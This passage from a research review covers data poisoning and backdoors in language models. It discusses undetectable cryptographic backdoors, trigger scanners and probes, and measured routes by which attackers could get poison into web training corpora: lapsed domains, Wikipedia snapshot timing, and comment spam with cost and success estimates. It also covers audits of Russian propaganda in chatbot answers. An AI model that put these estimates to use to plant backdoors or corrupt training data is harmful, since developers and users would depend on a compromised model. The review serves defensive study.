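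Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote would be impractical for a large language model. Dividing 11 trillion training tokens into 1,000 parts leaves 11 billion for each model, which at 20 tokens per weight suits a model of about 550 million weights. The developer would have 1,000 very small models instead of one large one, and would have to run all of them for every answer. A chatbot's votes would also be hard to count, because two models can give the same answer in different words.

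*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poison that any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the individual models learn from as little data as possible, and no other method could improve on it by more than that factor. The guarantee for voting covers backdoors as well as attacks without a trigger. For backdoors, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must have no effect on a model trained on clean data.

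### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

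Goldwasser and colleagues describe two main ways for a company that trains a model to hide a backdoor in it. The first adds a hidden check for a digital signature to any existing classifier. A tester who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The second works even when the tester can see the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Telling the result from a clean model would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this stronger result only for simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer.

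Both methods assume that the attacker controls the training process or the finished model, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who can only add data. Goldwasser and colleagues say that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because statistical defences can find the traces that poisoning leaves. The result matters most to a company that buys or downloads a finished model. In one remedy they discuss, the buyer supplies the random numbers for training and requires proof that the trainer followed the agreed algorithm, but producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

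A newer result favours the defender when the attacker can only poison data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) notes that a backdoored model uses labelled examples in the poisoned data to learn a rule for telling triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers about as well. Such a defender can therefore recover any rule that poisoning can plant. Poisoning can't plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples.

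Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers and two kinds of secret rule. The simple rule depended on the number in one secret position. The hard rule depended on all 16 numbers, combined with secret weightings. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the simple rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sides scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing.

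The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, but a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has none. It is of little use against a fixed string, which a single example would reveal, and matters more for triggers with endless variations, such as a writing style. The proof doesn't cover poisoned texts that the attacker has optimised against the secret, so it probably doesn't apply to the method of Bouaziz and colleagues.

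### Finding backdoors in finished models

A tester who has no examples of the trigger has to extract them from the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first makes the model reproduce text it memorised in training. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how closely their effects on the model match those of typical triggers.

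*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low error rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in 18. But the results are promising, and because a scanner of this kind doesn't depend on how the attacker got in, it can catch an insider's backdoor as well as an outsider's. It does need the model's weights, so a customer who can only send questions to a company's private model can't use it.

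The approach works less well when the model rarely reproduces its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor.

A search for triggers also can't find poison that has none, such as a planted preference. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models poisoned this way, and the scanner flagged none of them. The text it extracted from all 18 did contain fragments of the biased content, so a person reading that text might have noticed something. On a public model with an ordinary backdoor, the same scanner ranked the true trigger first.

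In the largest test so far, the auditor has the weights and a description of the behaviour to look for, but no training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They first tried using gradients to construct a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour. These methods never recovered a planted trigger, and instead found other strings that got past the models' safety training. A simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. They inserted about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared.

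However, they had put the planted trigger on the list of tokens. The test shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. If the trigger were an unknown pair of tokens from a list of that size, the auditor would have 576 million pairs to try. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They add that a model that is unusually easy to push past its safety training deserves suspicion, even if nobody can find the trigger.

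A backdoor may be easier to detect when someone triggers it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion weights, though the researchers already knew the triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work that used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect imminent misbehaviour in deliberately backdoored models. The probes scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and some did so without training on examples of the trigger. A company could run such a probe on every request if it operates the model itself and can read its internal activity.

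## Measurements of the open web: can an outsider get text into a corpus

In the pretraining experiments, researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves, but an outsider has to get it there through websites, crawlers and filters that other people control. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues were the first to study this step systematically, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and they looked for places where an outsider could know in advance which web content such a dataset would include.

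### Buying web addresses that a dataset lists

Some datasets are too large or too legally risky to publish whole, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses and each user downloads the contents. LAION-400M and COYO-700M are two such lists, with about 400 million and 750 million image addresses, each paired with a caption so that a model can learn to connect pictures with text. A user may download from a list years after the maintainer compiled it, and the owner of an address can change the image in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this gap.

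When the lease on a domain name lapses, an attacker can buy the name and control every address under it. In 2022 the researchers looked up the domains in ten image datasets and checked which lapsed ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or 0.01% of COYO-700M for $60 a year. With $1,000 to spend on each dataset, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each. A table in a later version of the paper covers thirteen datasets and gives minimums of 0.01% to 0.61%.

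Older lists are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. The list had taken nearly a year to compile, long enough for some of the domains collected early on to lapse.

Buying a domain only helps an attacker if people still download from the list, so the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested whether an attacker who can't change the captions can succeed by replacing only the images. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets, or 0.00025% of the dataset per target. The model trained on that copy gave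 the attacker's chosen label to 60% of the targets.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had used this attack. They found a single domain in one dataset that had changed hands and now served different images, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

Some maintainers responded by publishing hashes, short codes that reveal whether an image has changed. Six of the datasets had them by the time of the paper's later version, and the researchers had added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check protects only users who turn it on. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

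Split-view poisoning matters less for language models, because text corpora usually come as stored copies. Someone who buys a lapsed domain today can't change a page that Common Crawl archived last year. The buyer does become a source owner for the next crawl, but the new text enters the corpus only if the crawler returns and the text passes the filters.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

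Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia more closely than any other text source. Anyone can edit it, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably be gone before anyone copied the article. However, developers use the complete snapshots that Wikipedia offers, because it forbids crawlers from scraping the live site. A snapshot keeps each article as it was when copied, even if a volunteer reverts a malicious edit five minutes later. An attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can edit the article just beforehand, which the researchers call frontrunning.

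When they did the study, English Wikipedia produced two snapshots a month. The software went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed for most of a day, so the timing of one snapshot was a good guide to the next. The researchers could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these two measurements they estimated how many malicious edits would last into the snapshot:

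share of edits kept = average over all articles of (1 if the edit is in time, 0 if not) × (chance that nobody has reverted it yet)

They could narrow the true snapshot time of each article only to an interval, so they estimated cautiously. They counted an edit as too late for the snapshot if it came after the start of the interval, and they gave volunteers until the end of the interval to revert it. With the best timing, 6.5% of edits would have lasted until the snapshot.

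Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which would require editing every article. The figure is more useful as a success rate for a single edit. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in one snapshot would have to make about 3,800 edits in a day, or 160 an hour. The researchers acknowledge that bans and limits on editing speed would probably interfere. An attacker who targeted only a few articles would have a better chance, since they could repeat an edit after each reversion. The researchers made no edits, so all of this is an estimate from public records.

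Many smaller Wikipedias are easier targets than the English one. The same calculation for 35 other languages gave success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of them were higher than the English rate. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a given article will be copied. Multilingual corpora also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

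Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out and has since replaced its snapshot system. In January 2026, it ended its mid-month exports and prepared to retire the old files, saying the new ones are more stable. It now labels the old files as deprecated and publishes snapshots monthly, which gives an attacker half as many to target. The new exports also come with checksums, according to a Wikimedia log. Users can check these to detect changes made to a file after publication, but not a malicious edit that was already in the article when Wikimedia made the file.

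It is unclear whether an attacker could still predict the timing. Wikimedia built the new system on a platform that handles edits as a stream of events, so it may no longer read articles one by one. That would not necessarily help the defender, because the timing would be even easier to predict if the new system recorded every article as it stood at one announced moment.

### Comments on other people's pages

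Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern corpus, according to Graf and colleagues. They studied the ordinary web pages that supply most of the rest, and considered an attacker who uses software to post comments on those pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates how likely such comments are to be included in a corpus by following planted text through each stage of collection and filtering.

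They began with 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones of about 38 words and ran the pages through the software that Dolma 3 uses to extract plain text. The planted comment was still there 71.9% of the time. The pages then went through Dolma 3's filters. Rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of them, language filters passed 40.4% of those that remained, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5% for filtering as a whole. The inclusion probability for a page chosen at random is therefore:

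0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wants 250 planted comments in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

A program can skip the 96.6% of those pages that have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Each comment has a roughly 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of ending up in the corpus.

On the other hand, 250 comments contain far less text than the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 38 words has about 50. The agent backdoor, which made a model run a malicious command, took about 500,000 documents. The same survival rates give these estimates:

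| Poison that has to be in the corpus | Comments to post | Pages to try at random |
|---|---|---|
| 250 comments | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| As much text as in the gibberish experiment (8,400 comments) | 210,000 | 6.2 million |
| As many documents as in the agent experiment (500,000 comments) | 12.6 million | 370 million |

Nobody has tested whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more when each document is this short. If the number matters more, one person with commenting software could probably post enough documents for the simplest backdoor. The agent backdoor would take a spam operation so large that site owners and search companies would probably notice it.

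To test whether an attacker could improve these odds, Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed the filters. Survival did not rise significantly, probably because the filters score whole pages and one short comment does little to change a page's score. For the same reason, planted comments did almost as well as the real ones they replaced. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

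### What the comment estimate leaves out

The 0.13% is more likely to be too high than too low for an attacker who picks pages at random. To avoid harming live sites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, set to allow anonymous comments. On a real site, a spam filter or a moderator might delete the comment, and a stored copy of the page doesn't show whether the site has either. In a separate sample, only about 23% of the pages with comment sections accepted posts without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to try about 820,000 random pages to place 250 comments.

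The calculation also omits timing. HALFLIFE starts from pages that a crawler has already visited, but a new comment can enter a corpus only if the crawler returns while the comment is still there, and crawlers never revisit some pages.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran the same sample of unfiltered Common Crawl pages through the filters of three public corpora. C4's filters kept 15.3% of the sample, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM's kept 0.2%. A developer with very strict filters could therefore multiply the number of comments an attacker has to post, but would also discard nearly everything else. Commercial developers run their own crawlers and don't publish their filters, so outsiders can't calculate the figure for a leading commercial model.

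### Advertisements and machine rewriting

Buying automated advertisements doesn't get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, although it looks like an easier way to reach thousands of pages because site owners don't review each advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. None contained a text advertisement, and 92.9% were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it. When they opened 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but usually with a frame from another site whose contents the page itself can't read. About 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. These results don't rule out the sponsored articles that some publishers print among their own. Graf and colleagues left those out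 because the publisher approves each one, which makes them hard to place in large numbers.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison that has already passed the filters. They planted each of four kinds of poison in 257 to 310 pages and had a small OpenAI model paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages, and text that repeated the user's instructions survived in 1.0%. For the poison that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, the harmful answer survived in 70.0% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

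Rewriting therefore works best against the backdoor that needs the fewest documents. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would have to try more than 15 million random pages to get 250 samples of gibberish into the corpus, compared with about 285,000 for 250 brand claims. The paraphrasing model is more likely to remove random characters than a fluent opinion about an aircraft manufacturer, because random characters are out of place in an encyclopedia. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as the company file path in the agent experiment, might survive better than the rare string used here, but nobody has tested this.

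### Text that has already reached a corpus

Some opponents of AI run tools that serve false or meaningless pages to crawlers, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* searched Common Crawl for those pages. It started with eight public addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Output from three of them appeared in the archive, with 564 distinct documents between January and June 2026. Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, accounted for 14. The other 550 came from two "tarpits", mazes of machine-generated pages that waste a crawler's time. One is the public demonstration of a tool called Nepenthes, and the other is on a blogger's own site.

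Each tool's builders ran these three sites, so they were source owners with full control of their pages, but they could not control whether a crawler came or what it stored. Of the other five addresses, one blocked AI crawlers, one built its text only in the visitor's browser, one returned only messages refusing the request, and one contained ordinary blog posts. The fifth was an independent site that passed on Poison Fountain's output, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

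A page captured by Common Crawl may still be filtered out of a training corpus. FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, includes pages up to June 2025, by which time Common Crawl had captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb that drew on 36 of those captures and found one maze page among more than 443 million documents. When they ran stored maze pages through their own copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived, which is close to one in 36. A single page is weak evidence of the true survival rate, which could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1% and 15%. But it shows that text from a site built to obstruct crawlers can end up in a published training corpus.

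The filters were worse at stopping defective code than nonsense prose. The researchers judged 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code to be defective, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public set of filters for programming data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text passed, depending on the filters. For the code to reach a programming corpus, someone would first have to upload it to public repositories, where such corpora get their files. Whether a page passed generally depended on its format rather than on whether its contents were true.

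The researchers didn't train any models on this material, and most of it isn't designed to plant a particular behaviour. Five hundred pages of varied nonsense share no trigger, so there is no reason to think they would have the same effect as 250 copies of a backdoor.

### The cost of writing false medical articles

Producing the text is the cheapest part of an attack, as Alber, Yang and colleagues showed with medical misinformation in a paper in *Nature Medicine*. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary of the work by the US health agency AHRQ, describes the attack as simulated, with the researchers themselves planting false articles in a training corpus. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, the corpus was the Pile, a popular public collection.

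Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one test, the team replaced one million of the model's 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content. TechSpot reports that with 0.001% poison, more than 7% of the model's answers contained false information, though that figure alone doesn't show how much the poison contributed. The models also produced more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models the team had poisoned, according to NYU Langone.

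The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to write. They kept the poison at 0.001% of the corpus, so a corpus twenty times as large needs twenty times as many articles. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that for some behaviours the number hardly grows with the corpus, in which case 2,000 articles might be enough. But false medical claims, unlike the gibberish backdoor, have to outweigh contrary text in the corpus, so 40,000 is the safer estimate for misinformation.

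At the same share and price, poisoning a corpus of 11 trillion tokens would take 220,000 articles and cost only about $550. These estimates exclude the cost of getting the articles onto web pages and through the filters. The team points out that an attacker could hide false articles in the code of a web page, where crawlers might pick them up, but the experiment did not measure how many would reach a corpus. If articles survived at the same 4% rate as planted comments, an attacker would have to post about a million to get 40,000 into a corpus.

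### Cost, certainty and relevance to current corpora

The table compares these routes. Where a study measured only part of the route, the table says which part.

| Route | Cost to the attacker | Chance of getting in | Relevance to a language model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying lapsed domains (Carlini and colleagues) | $60 a year for 0.01% of a dataset | Near certain for anyone who downloads later without checking hashes | Low for text; higher for models that also train on images |
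| Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot (Carlini and colleagues) | Almost no money, but thousands of edits in a day for 250 articles | 6.5% per edit in English, before any filtering | Limited: the snapshot system has changed, and Wikipedia is a small part of the corpus |
| Posting comments (Graf and colleagues) | No price given; about 6,300 comments for 250 in the corpus | About 4% per comment, if the site accepts it and the crawler returns | High: ordinary web pages make up most of the corpus |
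| Writing false medical articles (Alber and colleagues) | Less than $100 for 40,000 articles, not counting placement | Not measured | High for the price of text; the test corpus is an older one |

Buying domains is the most certain route into a corpus, but it is the least relevant to text. It works because the attacker can see from a published list exactly which domains to buy. An attacker can't be as sure what a web crawl will include, so they have to compensate by posting more text. That text is easy to write but hard to post without attracting attention.

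This matters most for attacks that need many documents. A few thousand spam comments would hardly stand out on the web, and they might be enough for a backdoor as simple as the gibberish one. Nobody has yet followed an attack from posting text on sites the attacker doesn't own to finding the planted behaviour in a model that a developer trained on the resulting crawl. Researchers could do this ethically only with harmless text, and they would need either a developer's cooperation or an open corpus large enough to train on.

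Graf and colleagues expect attacks to be easier in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the corpus. The larger share may help little with a triggered backdoor, since the pretraining experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. An attacker planting a false claim gains more, because fewer true documents in a small language contradict it. Small languages may also have fewer moderators to remove the text before a crawler or a snapshot copies it.

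## Incidents, exposed data and surveys of organisations

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker changed a deployed language model by planting data for it to train on. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023, and none of the cases reported since then amounts to one. Researchers have found state propaganda in training data, and people have influenced chatbots' answers by writing web pages for the chatbots to retrieve. Companies have also left datasets and models where strangers could have altered them.

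The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. Ordinary users have no reason to report a backdoor they never trigger. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, and a company that found poison in its own data might not announce it. Planted web pages are easier to catch because chatbots often cite them. The public record therefore probably overstates how common retrieval cases are relative to training cases.

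### The Pravda network and the first audit

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. According to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, the network had about 150 domains and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Viginum, a French government agency, traced the network to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Few people read the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month.

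The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, inferred from this mismatch that the network was writing for machines. Its researchers called the tactic "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes it as corrupting language models from within. NewsGuard also quotes a statement of intent by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan runs a different set of fake news sites, and the network may have few readers because it is bad at attracting them.

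NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim, its staff wrote a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it, and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

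About 151 answers repeated a claim, so at least 95 of those contained no link to the network. Two of the ten chatbots don't show their sources, which explains some of the gap. The network also copies its material from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claim in the original. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty with search engines. Annotators labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported a Russian narrative, because mainstream sites also carried such pages.

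An earlier NewsGuard test gives another reason to doubt that the Pravda network caused the 33%. In July 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories that Dougan created, and they repeated those stories 32% of the time. Leading chatbots of that period may have repeated about a third of such claims whichever network spread them.

### The reply: thin coverage

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a second audit a few weeks after NewsGuard's report and came to a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, repeating each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the citation to back the false claim.

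The two audits found that chatbots linked to Pravda at similar rates, 12% and 8%. They found different rates of chatbots repeating the falsehoods, and their methods probably explain much of this difference. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to elicit misinformation, and NewsGuard counted an answer as a failure even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for this and for not publishing its full set of prompts. The audits also covered different chatbots, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed.

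Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Three of their 13 prompts were about well-known false claims that the press had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to those cited Pravda. Five prompts taken from NewsGuard led to 14 citations in 160 answers. Another five, about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories, led to 20 citations in 160 answers. The team argues that if the network had changed the models themselves, its influence should have appeared across all kinds of prompt.

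Nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot, but about two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim came from Gemini, which wasn't citing the network. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some false answers could be ordinary errors in which a model makes things up, but they think this unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes on the same prompts.

However, thin coverage does not rule out deliberate planting. A network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will be the main source on many minor subjects, whether or not it aims for them. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes how a claim can saturate fringe sites until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it. Alyukov and colleagues respond that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories, while Pravda translates everything. That is a fair argument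 about the operators' intentions, but a user who asks about an obscure subject can get Pravda's version either way.

### Newer audits

Later tests support the idea that coverage matters. In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six web-connected chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. The rate in NewsGuard's 2025 audit was 48%. The chatbots may have improved, but the 2026 test also left out the prompts designed to produce misinformation.

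NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which the earlier audits had not done. It counted a chatbot as failing if it didn't challenge a false claim at all, and a search engine as failing if every relevant link on its first page repeated the claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions.

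GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a much higher failure rate. GDI, which studies online disinformation, chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream outlets did not. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71% of its 128. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. One of Mistral's answers was a plain yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation.

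GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim without stating it as fact. When Claude repeated a claim, it stated it as fact 28% of the time, or in about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so 48% of the time, or in about 34% of all its answers. The models were also inconsistent. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, the answers ranged from denying there was any evidence to stating the capture as fact, so a single test of a chatbot can easily mislead.

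A third audit, by the British think tank Demos, focused on one outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, instead of one kind of subject. The Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the organisation in 2021, and it is under EU and US sanctions. Miller, who co-wrote the study, writes in *AI Manipulation* that Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian account of the study, the models used the outlet's material in a way that could help spread it in 16.6% of answers, for example by repeating its claims uncritically. In another 30.9% they discussed the subject without mentioning that the information came from a sanctioned source, and in 52% they rejected or refuted the claim.

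OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but disputes the claim that Russia designed the pages to influence AI models. The chatbots' answers can't show whether it did, since a page that the outlet wrote for human readers would have the same effect.

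| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, with some prompts designed to produce misinformation | 450 from ten chatbots | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts about Pravda claims | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims by three states, neutral and leading questions | 180 from six chatbots | About a quarter failed to debunk it fully |
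| Demos, 2026 | 50 claims by one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 from five models | 16.6% could help spread the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from two models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |

These percentages don't form a trend, because each audit defines failure differently. The choice of subject seems to affect the results most. There were almost no reliable pages to retrieve for the GDI questions, whereas NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every claim in the NPR test.

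Citation counts can mislead even more. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of chatbot responses, but the leading sources it counted include Al Jazeera, Turkey's Anadolu Agency and Pravda. A link to Al Jazeera doesn't show that anyone manipulated the chatbot. A journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR analysed the Pravda network's German site, which had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. Chatbots named the network as a source for only two of her 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

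### Has the propaganda reached the models' weights?

Several of the answers in these audits must have come from web search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's test cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. No developer could have crawled the article, trained a model on it and released the model in that time. The Volnoye answers also concerned events that were only weeks old.

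The 2025 audits could hardly have detected an effect on training in any case. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's digital research unit, found that Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024. The chatbots tested a few months later by NewsGuard and by Alyukov and colleagues could have learned very little from those articles, although some companies also run their own crawlers.

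By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 of these articles. DFRLab thinks the network's site settings made them easier to collect, since they give crawlers a full directory of pages. It concludes that so much propaganda will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, citing Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can compromise a model.

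That finding doesn't apply well to Pravda. The 250 documents all taught one response to a trigger that appeared nowhere else in the corpus, whereas Pravda's articles cover thousands of subjects and have no trigger. Even if each of the 40,000 articles repeated one of the 207 false claims that NewsGuard has catalogued, there would be fewer than 200 articles per claim on average before any filtering. Accurate reports in the same corpus would also contradict most of them. The risk is greater for a claim that nobody else has written about, because a training corpus can have data voids just as search results can.

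DFRLab also tested whether archived propaganda had entered a finished model. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a known article and checked whether the model could continue it. The team used older material because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

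This is good evidence that the RT article was in Meta's training data. It doesn't show that the model treats the article's claims as true, or that RT wrote it with AI in mind. The same test found no trace of another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab takes this to mean that archived pages don't always end up in a model's training data. That is true in general, but the test can't prove it for these pages, because a model may learn from a page without being able to reproduce it.

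Glassbridge, a group of public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media, built sites whose text loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl does not run that code, so it stored empty pages. It misses most online advertisements for the same reason. But the firms also hosted ordinary press releases, and Llama could reproduce one about a Chinese state television documentary almost word for word, along with some companies' phone numbers.

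The strongest evidence that a state can affect models through training concerns ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies and conclude that government control of the press already influences models through their training data. The researchers found state-coordinated media in open training corpora, ran pretraining experiments, audited commercial models and compared countries. Models answered questions about China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English.

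Waight and colleagues call this "institutional influence". A government that controls its newspapers shapes most of what people publish in its language, and developers then train models on that text. Nobody has to plant text or intend to influence a model, so this is not data poisoning in the sense of a deliberate attack. But it shows that a large enough body of one-sided text survives the filters and changes the answers of deployed models. A private attacker could not publish nearly as much text. The effect may not be fading. Messing, a co-author of the paper, repeated a test in which models complete phrases from state media, and newer models did so at substantially higher rates than those in the paper.

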